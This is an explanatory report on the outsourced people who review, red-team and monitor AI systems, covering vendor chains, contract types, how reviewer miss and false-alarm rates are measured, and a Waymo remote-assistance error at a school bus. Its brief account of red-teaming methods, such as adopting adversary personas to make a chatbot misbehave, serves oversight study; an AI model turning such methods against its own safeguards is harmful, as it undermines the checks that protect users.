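# Reliability of outsourced human reviewers, red teams and monitors who oversee AI systems

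## The people who check deployed AI, and who employs them

Companies that release AI systems to the public rely on people to check what those systems do. Some read conversations between a chatbot and its users and decide whether anything harmful happened. Some deliberately attack a system so that its makers can fix faults before malicious users find them. Others watch a system while it runs and take over when it fails. Many work through a contractor rather than directly for the company whose product they check, often for a few months at a time, and their hours rise and fall with the contractor's orders.

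The client is the company whose AI needs checking, and the vendor is the contractor that supplies the people to check it. How many errors these people catch depends partly on ordinary workplace factors, such as how long they stay, what training they get, how tired they are and whether a colleague looks at the same case. Researchers have studied these factors for decades in hospitals, cockpits and control rooms, but have barely begun to study them in AI oversight.

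### What the work consists of

A reviewer judges AI outputs, conversations or flagged cases one at a time. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) describes a French worker who checked whether a voice assistant had correctly understood its users' requests. OpenAI has people check ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user may be about to hurt someone, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*.

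A red teamer deliberately tries to make an AI system fail so that its faults can be fixed. The term comes from US military wargames, in which some personnel played the enemy. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". Computer security specialists adopted the term for staff who break into their own side's networks, and AI companies took it from them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) breaks the task into steps. The red teamer takes on the persona of an adversary, such as an online harasser, invents a plan that person might use against the system, and then judges whether the output is harmful. Sometimes the persona is an innocent user, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks a chatbot for diet advice. The essay draws on the writers' earlier studies and the history of content moderation (the removal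 of harmful posts from social media), and includes no new fieldwork. All four writers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft runs its own red teams.

A monitor watches an AI system while it is in use, or responds in its place. Remote assistants for driverless cars do this work. "Smart" cameras in French shops were supposed to alert security guards to suspected shoplifters automatically, but Tubaro and colleagues found that workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar, were doing the detecting by hand. This case is extreme because there was hardly any AI to monitor. But as is usual in monitoring, the workers watched a great deal of ordinary footage, occasionally saw a theft, and had little time to raise the alarm.

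Much of the reporting on people who read chatbot conversations is about a job related to checking deployed AI, which is rating answers to train a better model. Cox (2026) revealed in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, they summarise what the user wanted and then rate several versions of the chatbot's reply from one to seven. They mark replies down for flattery, emojis and stock AI phrasing. OpenAI runs its safety checks separately. Meta likewise told Fortune (2025) that its contractors help improve the quality of training data.

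Tubaro and colleagues call work on training data "preparation", the checking of a released product "verification", and the covert replacement of an algorithm by a person, as in the French shops, "impersonation". Estimates of how often checkers go wrong should treat preparation separately from the other two. One careless rating among many mostly has little effect on training, unless a lot of raters make the same mistake. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to a contractor who sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose, and who doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of others rating too. When a safety reviewer passes a dangerous conversation, no other ratings offset the error, unless the client pays for a second look. Training work and safety review share vendors, contracts and working conditions, so reporting on training work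 is decent evidence of how clients and vendors engage people, but it is poor evidence of how many harmful cases reviewers let through.

### From client to worker

According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian summary of Cox's reporting, OpenAI is the client for Project Lily and Mercor is the vendor. Mercor recruits people with professional skills for AI work, and it organises the project through a recruiting firm, Crossing Hurdles. One reviewer in North America earns over $50 an hour.

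Microsoft has workers, whom it calls judges, complete small tasks that help to improve its AI through software called the Universal Human Relevance System. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges do not sign up with Microsoft directly but through a vendor such as Clickworker, Appen or OneForma, which handles registration, payment and support. One respondent to the paper's survey described a payment going from Microsoft's system to Clickworker, which held it for 39 days, then to PayPal and, at the start of the next month, to the worker's card.

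Chains can be much longer. The French worker who checked the voice assistant served an American technology company through four firms in four countries. A Chinese platform posted the job on a Japanese website and recruited through a Spanish subcontractor, while a contractor in Italy managed the work from day to day.

A client can closely control outsourced work even when another firm is the legal employer. Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, employed people in Nairobi to train Meta's AI systems until Meta ended the contract in April 2026. One of them told Arends (2026), in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, that the work took place entirely in Meta's own software. Meta's tracking system logged productivity and bathroom breaks, while Sama kept only the attendance record. Yet on the question of responsibility for the workers, Meta named Sama as the employer, and Sama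 pointed to its compliance with Kenyan law. The German development agency GIZ (2026) attributes this split to the industry's structure, in which layers of intermediaries separate the firms that profit from the work from the firms legally responsible for working conditions.

Workers often do not know who they are ultimately working for. According to Brookings, Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a large vendor to technology companies. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) mapped these platforms and found that job adverts commonly leave out the final client and that many workers must sign a confidentiality agreement before they start. This is a problem for reliability because a reviewer who does not know which product a case comes from cannot judge how much harm a mistake would do there, and has nobody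 to ask.

### Five kinds of contract

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) sorts red teamers into hired professionals, outsourced contractors, crowd workers and unpaid volunteers, based on how organisers pay them, how much expertise the work demands and how closely they are tied to the organiser. The same categories work for reviewers and monitors if a vendor's permanent and fixed-term staff are counted separately, because contract type affects how long people stay.

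An in-house employee is on the client's own payroll. Gillespie and colleagues note that in-house red teamers typically have job security, but they may not be free to refuse a red-teaming request and may have little training in the languages, history or ethics needed to understand a given harm.

A vendor employee has an ordinary employment contract with a firm such as Sama and can stay in the job for years. The woman who spoke to Arends had been at Sama for more than ten years and earned about $230 a month before tax.

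A fixed-term worker has a similar contract, but with an end date that usually depends on the client's order. Tubaro and colleagues found many fixed-term workers in Madagascar, where data workers have an office, colleagues and a manager but often only a short contract, because foreign demand fluctuates.

An independent contractor is legally a one-person business. The vendor hires the contractor for a particular project and pays by the hour or task, with no promise of further work. Mercor's reviewers are independent contractors.

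Crowd workers pick up single tasks from an online platform and are paid only if the client accepts the result. Silva points out in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that Amazon advertises a round-the-clock pool of more than 500,000 such workers to its cloud customers. The boundary with independent contracting is blurry. Silva lists Mercor among the crowdwork platforms, while Clickworker and Appen, which began as open marketplaces, now also recruit, train and supervise groups for specific projects.

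These contracts are spread unevenly over the three kinds of work. In Madagascar, Tubaro and colleagues saw verification only inside formal companies. In France, combinations of firms and platforms handled it because the tasks were complex or sensitive, while the open marketplaces mostly supplied training data. They attribute this to clients wanting trust and accuracy when they hand over confidential material, and volume when they need a million labelled pictures. The pattern seems to have loosened since their fieldwork, which dates from 2018 to 2022, mostly before the public had chatbots, so studies of anonymous crowd workers are probably more relevant to AI oversight than it would suggest. Dias found Brazilians who judged posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen, on subjects as hard as politics and floods. They earned about ten US cents a post and were expected to judge 40 an hour,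 which leaves 90 seconds for each. Red teaming is moving the same way. For an early project, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, enlisted several hundred untrained crowd workers and told them to make its chatbot behave badly. Gillespie and colleagues see a growing effort to shift the job from company staff to outside vendors, often overseas.

### Scale, and what clients keep to themselves

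Silva compiled the best public list of the vendors for SOMO, a Dutch non-profit centre that studies multinational companies. Arends dates the list to March 2026. Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediary companies for data work. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the labour happens elsewhere. Silva worked from press reports, trade union statements and company publications, and says the list is probably incomplete. Her report also cites a Crunchbase figure for the whole sector of almost 500 companies that collect and label AI data.

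Vendors generally depend more on their big clients than the clients depend on them. Some vendors get between 14 and 48 per cent of their revenue from a single client, while the big clients use several vendors at once and can move work between them. Labour standards at the vendors look weak where they have been tested. Fairwork, a research project that scores labour platforms, has assessed four of the 30 vendors, and all four scored below five out of ten.

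A single OpenAI project can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained, and some of them only review the work of others. A freelancer told Bianet's *Humans in the machine* that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the project's workforce tripled. All these numbers combine people who check AI already in use with people who label pictures, rate answers for training or record their own voices, and nobody outside the companies can separate them.

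Clients do not publish their outsourced reviewers' turnover (the number who leave in a year divided by the average number of staff), tenure (time in this particular job), weekly hours, or error rates by vendor. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which human annotation services they used. When Dias asked Meta and Appen how they trained the Brazilian reviewers, both declined to answer. Some of the unpublished figures almost certainly exist, since Meta's software was recording daily productivity in Nairobi, and Kings Korodi, who co-founded a Kenyan group for technology workers, told Arends that accuracy scores are used in deciding who keeps a job.

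Surveys of workers fill a little of the gap. Raymond and colleagues surveyed several hundred data workers in Egypt, who spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. Nearly half had another job, and for almost two-thirds of those it was full-time. Most had been on their platforms for less than seven months when surveyed, but this doesn't give a turnover rate because it doesn't show how long they would eventually stay. The sample also includes people whose tasks were liking videos or testing apps. Still, clients who hire through the same platforms should expect a workforce that is part-time, new to the job and often employed elsewhere.

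### Evidence from other workplaces

Little has been measured directly about how reliably people oversee AI systems, so the evidence has to come from other workplaces. Hospitals, airlines, nuclear plants, airport screening services and railways also depend on people to notice when something is wrong, sometimes late at night and sometimes as contractors. Regulators in many countries require these workplaces to record staffing, training and accidents. Gillespie and colleagues argue for learning from other occupations, such as content moderators, emergency responders and police investigators, but their concern is psychological harm. The case for borrowing findings about error rates is that limits on attention, memory and sleep apply to people in every industry. The tasks differ, however, and four questions about the task help to decide whether a finding carries over.

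Prevalence, the share of all cases that are harmful, determines how much practice a checker gets. Suppose one case in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer working at the Brazilian pace of 40 cases an hour would meet one about every 25 hours, or about once a fortnight at the Egyptian average of 12.3 hours a week. If software has already sifted the queue so that one case in five is harmful, the same reviewer meets eight an hour. Findings from airport screening, where real bombs are very rare, apply much better to the unsifted queue than to the sifted one. They apply least to red teamers, because red teamers set out to produce harmful events.

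An anaesthetist who gets a dose wrong sees the effect on the patient within minutes and can learn from it. A red teamer also sees at once whether an attack worked, but may never learn whether anyone fixed the fault. A reviewer who passes a harmful conversation may hear nothing, because word of the mistake would have to pass back through every firm in the chain. Firms sometimes withhold feedback on purpose. OpenAI contractors who check their colleagues' work for signs of AI use are instructed not to explain what made them suspicious, because an explanation would help people hide their AI use. Where workers get no feedback, years in the job may add less skill than they do for an anaesthetist.

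Rules for reviewing AI probably change more often than railway signals, which mean the same thing from year to year. One Project Lily reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. That was training work, but safety rules for a new product are unlikely to be much more stable. Red teams have had to invent their own lists of harms as they worked. Experience accumulates when rules are stable, but when they change every few weeks, some of it goes out of date, and an experienced reviewer may confidently apply last month's rule. Long tenure is therefore probably less valuable for AI reviewers than railway studies suggest, and repeated training is probably more valuable.

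How far staffing research applies to reviewers depends partly on whether they work alone or in a group. Much of the best research concerns what happens when members change in groups such as flight crews, surgical teams and control rooms, where colleagues can catch a slip. Most of the French workers in the study by Tubaro and colleagues did their tasks at home, often without any contact with peers, clients or intermediaries. Appen's terms forbid workers to discuss confidential information in outside chat groups, though workers on such platforms form these groups anyway, and one Egyptian respondent ran about twenty. Malagasy data workers share an office in Antananarivo and talk to colleagues and managers every day. A hospital study of what a ward loses when an experienced nurse leaves is therefore relevant to that office, but only its findings on individual skill apply to a reviewer who has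 never met another reviewer.

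## How a reviewer's reliability is measured

Studies of hospitals, cockpits and control rooms mostly describe human reliability as an error rate, and anyone applying those rates to reviewers has to know what each one is a share of. A reviewer's miss rate is the share of harmful conversations that the reviewer passes as harmless, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that the reviewer flags as harmful. Where harm is rare, a miss rate of 10 per cent may mean a handful of mistakes a day, while a false alarm rate of 2 per cent means hundreds.

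### Fifty harmful conversations among 50,000

Suppose a client sends a vendor 50,000 chatbot conversations a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 50 harmful conversations and 49,950 harmless ones. If each reviewer judges 400 conversations in an eight-hour day, the vendor needs 125 reviewers, and each has 72 seconds per conversation.

If there are 50 harmful conversations a day, a miss rate of 10 per cent lets five through each day, or 1,825 a year. A miss rate of 20 per cent lets through ten a day, or 3,650 a year. The difference matters a great deal if the harm is a user planning to hurt someone.

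Suppose 50 of 50,000 conversations are harmful, and reviewers flag 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 2 per cent of the harmless ones (the false alarm rate). They flag 45 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones, so only about 4 per cent of the 1,044 flags are correct. Whoever checks the flags has to read about 22 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

The reviewers are right about 98 per cent of the harmless conversations they read, but there are so many of these that the 2 per cent they wrongly flag far outnumber the harmful conversations. If software sifted the queue first, so that one case in five was harmful, the same reviewers with the same error rates would flag 9,000 harmful cases and 800 harmless ones, and 92 per cent of their flags would be correct. The share of flags that are correct therefore depends at least as much on how common harmful cases are in the queue as on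 the reviewers.

The queue in turn depends on the AI. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each system answered a clinical question, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan, and stated how confident it was. An oversight rule then determined which answers went to a human. GPT-5.4 got 72.8 per cent of the audits right by itself and Sonnet 5 got 72.5 per cent, which is practically the same. To bring the human and the AI together up to 76 per cent, though, the rule had to send people 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's. Presumably Sonnet 5's doubts were a better guide to its mistakes. A client that swaps one model for another can thus change how many cases its reviewers see, and how many of those are bad, while the reviewers' own skill stays the same. (Most of the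 researchers work at Scale AI, which also sells data labour.)

Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless where harm is rare, though it is an obvious score to put in a contract. The table compares four imaginary teams that each review the same 50,000 conversations.

| Team | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Harmful cases missed per day | False flags per day | Share of flags that are real | Overall accuracy |
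|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 2% | 5 | 999 | 4.3% | 97.99% |
| Careless | 20% | 2% | 10 | 999 | 3.8% | 97.98% |
| Reluctant to flag | 20% | 0.63% | 10 | 316 | 11% | 99.35% |
| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 50 | 0 | none | 99.90% |

The careless team misses twice as many harmful conversations as the careful one, but its score is only a hundredth of a percentage point lower. The team that passes every conversation without reading it scores highest.

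### Sensitivity and threshold

The careless team and the reluctant team both miss 20 per cent, but for different reasons. Psychologists tell these reasons apart using signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar in the 1950s. The theory assumes that every case gives the reviewer some impression of how harmful it is. Harmful cases seem more harmful on average, but some harmless conversations look alarming and some harmful ones look innocent. The reviewer flags any case whose impression is stronger than a threshold.

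Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell the two groups apart. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), which equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). The hit rate is one minus the miss rate, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For the careful team, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so d′ is about 3.3. For the careless team it is 2.9. The reluctant team has the same d′ as the careful team, but it requires more evidence before it flags anything.

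The remedy depends on the reason. More training or more time per case could help the careless team. The reluctant team can already tell harmful conversations from harmless ones, so retraining it would mostly waste money. It needs different instructions, or a manager who stops complaining about false flags.

A lower threshold also produces more false alarms. If the careful team wanted to miss 5 per cent of harmful conversations instead of 10 per cent, without getting any better at telling cases apart, its false alarm rate would rise from 2 to about 4.5 per cent. It would raise roughly 1,270 more false flags a day to catch two or three more harmful conversations. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm, and the decision is the client's. If the client doesn't decide, each reviewer will settle on a threshold alone, and people tend to drift towards passing cases when harmful ones are rare.

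Calculating d′ assumes that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true for real cases. It also requires knowing which cases were harmful.

### When nobody knows the right answer

For much of the work, nobody knows the correct answer. Reasonable people disagree about whether a joke is harassment or whether a diet question is a sign of illness. Vendors can still give the same cases to two reviewers and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement has the same weakness as overall accuracy, since two people who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when two reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected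 by chance.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations and each flags 20, with ten flags in common. They agree on those ten and on the 970 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 98 per cent. Two people who each flagged 2 per cent at random would agree 96.08 per cent of the time, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. Kappa is much lower than raw agreement because it corrects for chance, and it better reflects that the reviewers shared only half their flags.

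Kappa also depends on prevalence, which makes it hard to compare across queues. If the two reviewers each flagged 500 of the 1,000 and again disagreed on 20, their raw agreement would still be 98 per cent, but kappa would be 0.96. A vendor's kappa could therefore rise sharply when its staff move from an unfiltered queue to one filtered for items likely to be flagged, even if no reviewer improved.

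Reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer because they learned the same mistaken rule or secretly asked the same chatbot. High agreement is good evidence that the guidelines are clear, but weaker evidence that reviewers catch harm.

### Test items and short contracts

The client or vendor can add seeded test items, which have known answers, to a reviewer's queue to measure reliability when the correct answers to ordinary cases are unknown. Ideally, the reviewer cannot tell the test items from the other cases. The miss rate is the share of harmful test items the reviewer fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones the reviewer flags.

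It takes more of them than one might expect. Suppose the client accepts a miss rate of 10 per cent and wants to know whether a particular reviewer actually misses 20 per cent. It runs a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, meaning that it will wrongly accuse, or wrongly praise, a 10 per cent misser about once in 20 tries. It also wants 80 per cent power, meaning that it will detect a true 20 per cent misser four times in five. The standard formula for the number of harmful cases is

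n = [(1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]²

The top line comes to 0.588 + 0.337 = 0.925. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 85.5, so the client needs 86 harmful cases. On average, a reviewer with a 10 per cent miss rate will miss between eight and nine of them, and one with a 20 per cent miss rate will miss about 17. The client should become suspicious at 15 misses. The first reviewer will reach 15 by bad luck about 2 per cent of the time. The second will reach it about three times in four, a little short of the target because the formula is an approximation and misses come in whole numbers.

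Without test items, a reviewer who reads 400 conversations a day meets two harmful ones in a working week. Collecting 86 takes 215 working days, or about ten months. A reviewer on a three-month contract will meet only about 25. Among 25 harmful cases, a reviewer who misses 20 per cent on average has about a one in four chance of missing three or fewer, which looks respectable, and one who misses 10 per cent on average has about a one in ten chance of missing five or more. Chance would therefore have a large influence on which contracts the client renews. A reviewer working the Egyptian average of 12.3 hours a week, at 40 cases an hour, would need more than three years to meet 86 harmful cases.

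Comparing two reviewers is harder still, because both scores are uncertain. To establish that one misses 20 per cent of harmful cases and the other 10 per cent, the client needs to test each on about 200 harmful cases, which takes roughly 500 working days.

Even these figures are generous, because they assume that someone knows which 86 cases were harmful. The missed cases are mixed in with all the other conversations the reviewer passed as harmless. In the example of 50,000 conversations a day, the careful team passes 48,956, and five of those are harmful. A supervisor who rereads 1,000 of the passed conversations at random has about a one in ten chance of finding any of the five.

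False alarms are far easier to measure than misses. Telling a reviewer with a 4 per cent false alarm rate from one with 2 per cent takes about 480 harmless cases, which a reviewer sees in little more than a day. Somebody also usually checks flagged cases again, which exposes the false alarms. Supervisors therefore soon learn which reviewers flag too much, but may never notice those who miss harmful cases because they flag too little.

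Seeding the queue with harmful test items shortens the wait. If one case in 100 is a test item, a reviewer gets four a day and reaches 86 in about a month. But the test items then outnumber the real harmful cases ten to one, so the reviewer sees harm about 11 times as often and probably watches for it more closely. The miss rate on test items may therefore be lower than the reviewer's miss rate would be without them, although the closer attention may improve safety.

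Test items must also resemble real cases, because obvious ones inflate everyone's score. Somebody must recheck the answer key whenever the guidelines change, or reviewers will lose marks for following the new rule. The test items should differ from those used in training. Chatrath and colleagues took a similar precaution with their AI systems, choosing each oversight rule on one set of cases and testing it on others.

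Short contracts make it much harder to measure individual reviewers than to measure groups. The 125 reviewers in the example together see 50 harmful conversations a day. Using test items, a client could find out within days whether people in their first month miss more than people in their sixth, or whether the night shift misses more than the day shift, even though it could not yet judge any one reviewer. Group measurements are more useful for staffing decisions, and a large client could start making them now.

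### What targets do to scores

Accuracy scores already help to decide who keeps a job in Kenya, and scores change when somebody's job or contract depends on them.

If a client requires 99 per cent overall accuracy, the careful team in the table fails and the reluctant team passes, although it misses twice as many harmful conversations. If the client instead audits only flagged cases and pays according to the share that are real, the reluctant team does better again, because 11 per cent of its flags are real, compared with 4 per cent of the careful team's. Under either target, a sensible vendor would tell its reviewers to flag less, without any need to cheat, and more harmful conversations would get through.

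Scoring reviewers on agreement with a colleague also encourages them to answer "harmless". When 999 cases in 1,000 are harmless, that answer is the most likely to match a colleague's, so a reviewer who is unsure has the best chance of scoring well by giving it.

Targets based on test items are better, but reviewers have a strong incentive to learn to recognise the items, and could easily share them in the online groups that data workers run for themselves. Using a small number of items also leads to unfair dismissals. If a vendor gives each reviewer 20 harmful test items a month and dismisses anyone who misses four or more, a reviewer whose true miss rate is 10 per cent has about a 13 per cent chance of being dismissed in any one month, and a better than even chance within six months. A reviewer whose true miss rate is 20 per cent has about a 40 per cent chance of keeping the job in any given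 month. The rule would remove many competent people and replace them with people new to the job.

How much of this goes on at real vendors is hard to say, because the targets are in private contracts.

### What companies have to publish

Content moderation is the established job most similar to reviewing AI conversations. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish a transparency report every six months. The report must give the number of people who moderate content for EU users, broken down by language, and describe their qualifications, training and support. These requirements do not cover turnover, tenure or weekly hours.

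Platforms must publish indicators of accuracy and a possible error rate for their automated moderation systems, but they have no such duty for their human moderators. For human decisions, the reports give the number of complaints and how many decisions the platform reversed as a result.

A reversal rate is different from an error rate. Say a platform removes 10,000 posts, receives 500 complaints and restores 200 posts. It has reversed 40 per cent of the decisions that people complained about and 2 per cent of its removals. Neither number is the false alarm rate, because calculating that requires knowing how many harmless posts the moderators reviewed. Both numbers also depend on how many people complain. Complaints reveal few of the harmful posts that moderators miss, because someone who reported a post may complain when it stays up, but a post that nobody reported produces no complaint.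 Even in the most heavily regulated case, outsiders can learn how many moderators speak Polish, for example, but can't tell how many harmful posts the moderators let through.

### The school bus in Austin

Driverless cars are one of the few areas of AI oversight where a government agency has described a single human error in detail. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs monitors that it calls remote assistance agents. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet drove over four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. It has grown since then. Two recalls late in 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) on AutoSpies, a car enthusiasts' site.

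When a car's software is unsure about something, it sends a question to a pool of agents, none of whom is assigned to watch a particular car. An available agent certified for that kind of question answers, usually within seconds, and the software then decides whether to use the answer. Because agents handle single cases one after another, their employer could score them exactly as it would score a reviewer.

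About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. In a letter of 17 February 2026, Waymo told Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating the industry, that vendors oversee the Philippine agents under Waymo's direct supervision. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and dealings with the police.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop in that situation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what happened from video.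 The Waymo car stopped first, and three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed while it waited for an answer. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. One more car followed it. There was no crash.

This was a miss, as defined above. Human oversight also made the outcome worse, since the car had already done the right thing before it asked. To calculate the miss rate, an outsider would need to know how many times cars had asked about buses that really were loading children, and how many of those times agents had wrongly answered "No". Without those counts, they cannot tell whether the rate is impressive, such as one in 1,000, or alarming, such as one in ten.

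Neither number is public. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often their remote assistants intervene, and all seven refused to tell him, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied only that the frequency varies. May Mobility called the figures confidential and argued that they would mislead because companies do not count in a standard way. This objection has some merit, since Tesla's assistants may drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour while the other companies' assistants mostly give advice. But it justifies adopting a common definition rather than withholding the figures.

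Waymo objected that the raw number of requests has little meaning, because the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. If so, Waymo should publish the number of answers that the cars acted on. It keeps detailed counts of requests by city and time of day, and it scores its agents on "correctness and handling time", but it gave Markey no figures for either score. In its letter, dated five weeks after the incident in Austin, it also declined, citing confidentiality, to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part.

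Waymo's supervisors check a sample of each agent's work. If the sample is random and wrong answers about school buses are rare, as Waymo presumably hopes, the checks will seldom find one. A supervisor rereading passed conversations has the same difficulty. In Austin, cameras on the bus recorded the error, but nothing comparable records the errors of someone who reviews chatbot conversations.

The agent who answered "No" was in Michigan, but Markey's office treated the error as a reason to worry about staff overseas. In its report, the office questioned whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown the agent an out-of-date picture. Waymo's Philippine agents need only a local licence, and their median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. The extra tenth of a second would hardly have mattered, because the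 bus was standing still. So far there is no evidence that staffing caused the error. The NTSB has not said who employed the agent, how long the agent had been doing the job, how many hours into a shift the agent was, or how many other questions came in that morning. Any of these could have contributed, and so could a poor camera angle or a badly worded prompt.

The number of stopped school buses that Waymo cars have illegally passed also doesn't show how reliable the company's remote assistants are, because most of those incidents may not have involved a person. Texas officials had counted at least 19 by December 2025, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that month. In its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025),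 it blamed a software update that made cars too likely to move out of a bus's way. The filing does not mention remote assistants. Waymo had corrected the software in every car by 17 November, eight weeks before a remote assistant's wrong answer led a car to pass a stopped school bus.

The official inquiries are still open. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported that the NTSB has added another passing, on 25 March 2026, to its investigation. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause for the January incident. When the investigation began in January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*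 (2026) reported that Markey has separately asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's software correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo installed the correction. Waymo replied that it has had no citations over school buses since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The software or the agents may have improved, or the cars may now send the agents fewer questions about buses. Nobody outside Waymo can tell which without knowing how many questions the agents received and how many they answered wrongly.

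## Short contracts and the training of reviewers

Reviewers in their first month probably miss more harmful conversations than reviewers in their sixth. How much this matters depends on how big the gap is, how fast newcomers close it and how many newcomers the vendor has at any one time. Short contracts raise the number of newcomers and give vendors less reason to train reviewers, since a vendor loses the benefit of the training when a reviewer leaves after three months.

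### How people gain and lose skill

Psychologists distinguish knowing facts (declarative knowledge) from knowing how to do something (procedural knowledge). New reviewers who have read the client's guidelines can recite the definition of a threat, but they have to compare each conversation with it point by point. After thousands of conversations, they recognise an ordinary threat at once and can spend their time on unusual ones. Tatel's doctoral dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Georgia Institute of Technology, 2023), gives the example of a novice chef who has memorised a difficult recipe but cannot yet cook it under time pressure.

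People usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly, and in many tasks each doubling of practice brings roughly the same proportional improvement. Suppose reviewers miss 30 per cent of harmful conversations after their first 400 conversations, and each doubling cuts their miss rate by a fifth. They will miss 24 per cent after 800 conversations, 19 per cent after 1,600 and 10 per cent after 12,800. A full-time reviewer who judges 400 conversations a day reaches 12,800 in 32 working days. Someone who works 12.3 hours a week, the Egyptian average, at 40 conversations an hour needs six months. Although these miss rates are invented, the difference in hours is real, so tenure in months overstates the experience of part-time reviewers.

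Skills fade when people stop using them. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from about 50 articles. In a typical experiment, researchers train a group to a set standard, test it immediately, and test it again after days or months without practice. The loss is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person.

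Arthur and colleagues found no loss within a day, a loss of about one standard deviation within a week, and a loss of 1.27 standard deviations after more than a year. (Their abstract gives 1.4 for the last figure, but their table gives 1.27.) A loss of 1.27 means that the average person does worse than about 90 per cent of trainees did straight after training. But the average loss after one to three months was only 0.65, less than after a week. The results for each length of time come from different studies of different tasks, so they don't form the forgetting curve of a single skill. Only three results cover more than a year, and 88 per cent of all the results came from laboratories.

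Performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on average on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and by 0.75 on physical tasks. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32. Reviewing conversations is cognitive work that clients need done accurately, so the larger loss applies in both comparisons. Reviewers may lose slightly less because their task is to recognise harm when it appears, and people lost a little less on tests of recognition (0.85) than on tests of recall (0.96). Losses were much larger when the second test took place under different conditions from the first (2.07 against 0.94), though only four results support the larger figure. If it holds up, reviewers who train on textbook examples will remember less of their training when they face messier real conversations.

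*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), by Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, is a far larger analysis, using 1,344 results from 457 reports. For each extra month without use, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. At these rates, a reviewer who spends four months between contracts would lose about a third of a standard deviation more in accuracy than one who starts again immediately.

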